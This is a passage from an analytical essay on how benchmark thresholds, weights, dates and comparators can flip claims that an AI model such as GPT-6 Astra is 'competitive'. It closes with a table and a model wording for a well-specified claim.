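The pass mark also means different things on different indexes. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Sol's score is 98% of Astra's, so it passes easily. On v4.3 of the Intelligence Index, Sol scored 47 against Astra's 53, or 89%, so it fails.

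Epoch's index has no meaningful zero, so percentages of a model's score mean little. A pass mark of 95% of Astra's score would allow a model to be more than 8 points behind, which is over six months of progress at 15 points a year. For an index like this one, it makes more sense to set the tolerated gap in points or weeks than in percent.

Lee's breakdown by subject also differs from the terminal-task results. Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering and Astra scored 164, while Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics. Whether Astra is ahead on the skills closest to AI research depends on which of these tests one trusts, and the gaps are small either way.

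### Ten weeks later

The September verdicts didn't last. By 17 November, as Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 5 points more than GPT-6 Astra and still trailed Claude Fable 5.2. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57, about the same as GPT-6 Astra. (The original Astra seems to have gained 4 points since September, presumably because the index had changed again.)

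These figures imply that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 62 and Fable 5.2 scored more than that. The original Astra therefore had at most about 57 / 62 = 92% of the strongest rival's score. It had shared first place in September but now failed a 95% test, although it had not become worse.

The open-weight column changed too. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 in early November by Raschka's measure, and Fable 5.1 had been level with Astra. So Astra's margin over the best open model probably shrank from 20% to almost nothing in about two months. Only the column for the company's own unconstrained version stays the same over time, because neither model improves after release unless OpenAI changes the safeguards.

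Price can also reverse a verdict. Artificial Analysis found in September that Astra cost $3.26 per index task, compared with $7.63 for Fable 5.1, so the tie in scores understates how well Astra competed with it. But GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model, scored 42 at $0.25 per task. Astra scored 26% higher and cost 13 times as much. By November, OpenAI's own GPT-6.2 Sol scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra for roughly 15% of the cost.

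### What a claim should state

Anyone who calls a proposal competitive should state six things. The table starts with the invented design's best claim, that it keeps up with its strongest rival on paid work, and changes one of the six at a time.

| What to state | The claim | A change that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Winning a share of the economy | Speeding up research: 92%, fails |
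| Tasks and weights | Everyday work 0.9, AI research 0.1, cyber attack 0 | 1% on cyber attack: 94.8%, fails |
| Comparator | The strongest rival | None here, since the design also passes against the other two |
| Date | The day of the test | The rival improves by 1%: 94.7%, fails |
| Combining rule | Weighted average of ratios | Worst ratio on the two paid tasks: 92%, fails |
| Tolerated gap | 5% | 4%: fails |

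Five of the six items on the list can turn a pass into a fail, most of them through a change that few readers would notice. The comparator is the exception only because this design does so well on everyday work. For the design that scored 90 on everything, the comparator would matter most.

The purpose comes first because it limits the other choices. Without a stated purpose, a reader can't tell whether the weights reflect the job the system has to do or the tests it happens to pass.

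Astra suggests that the claim should also specify which version of the design the scores come from. A developer shouldn't combine the hacking score of a restricted version with the safety record of the public one.

A developer who states all this can still try several combinations and publish the best. Choosing the six before testing would help, and so would reporting how far each choice can move before the verdict changes, as with the 0.8% weight on cyber attack. A claim that holds only when that weight is below 0.8% deserves much less confidence than one that holds up to 16.7%, even though both count as a pass.

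For Astra, a claim that meets these requirements might read: "For general office, coding and science work in early September 2026, GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1, the strongest model from another company, on the weighted average of Intelligence Index v4.3. We count anything above 95% as keeping up. The index hardly tests hacking, and the public version of Astra won't write exploits." This is less impressive than "state-of-the-art", but a security team that needs exploits can see that the claim doesn't cover its work.
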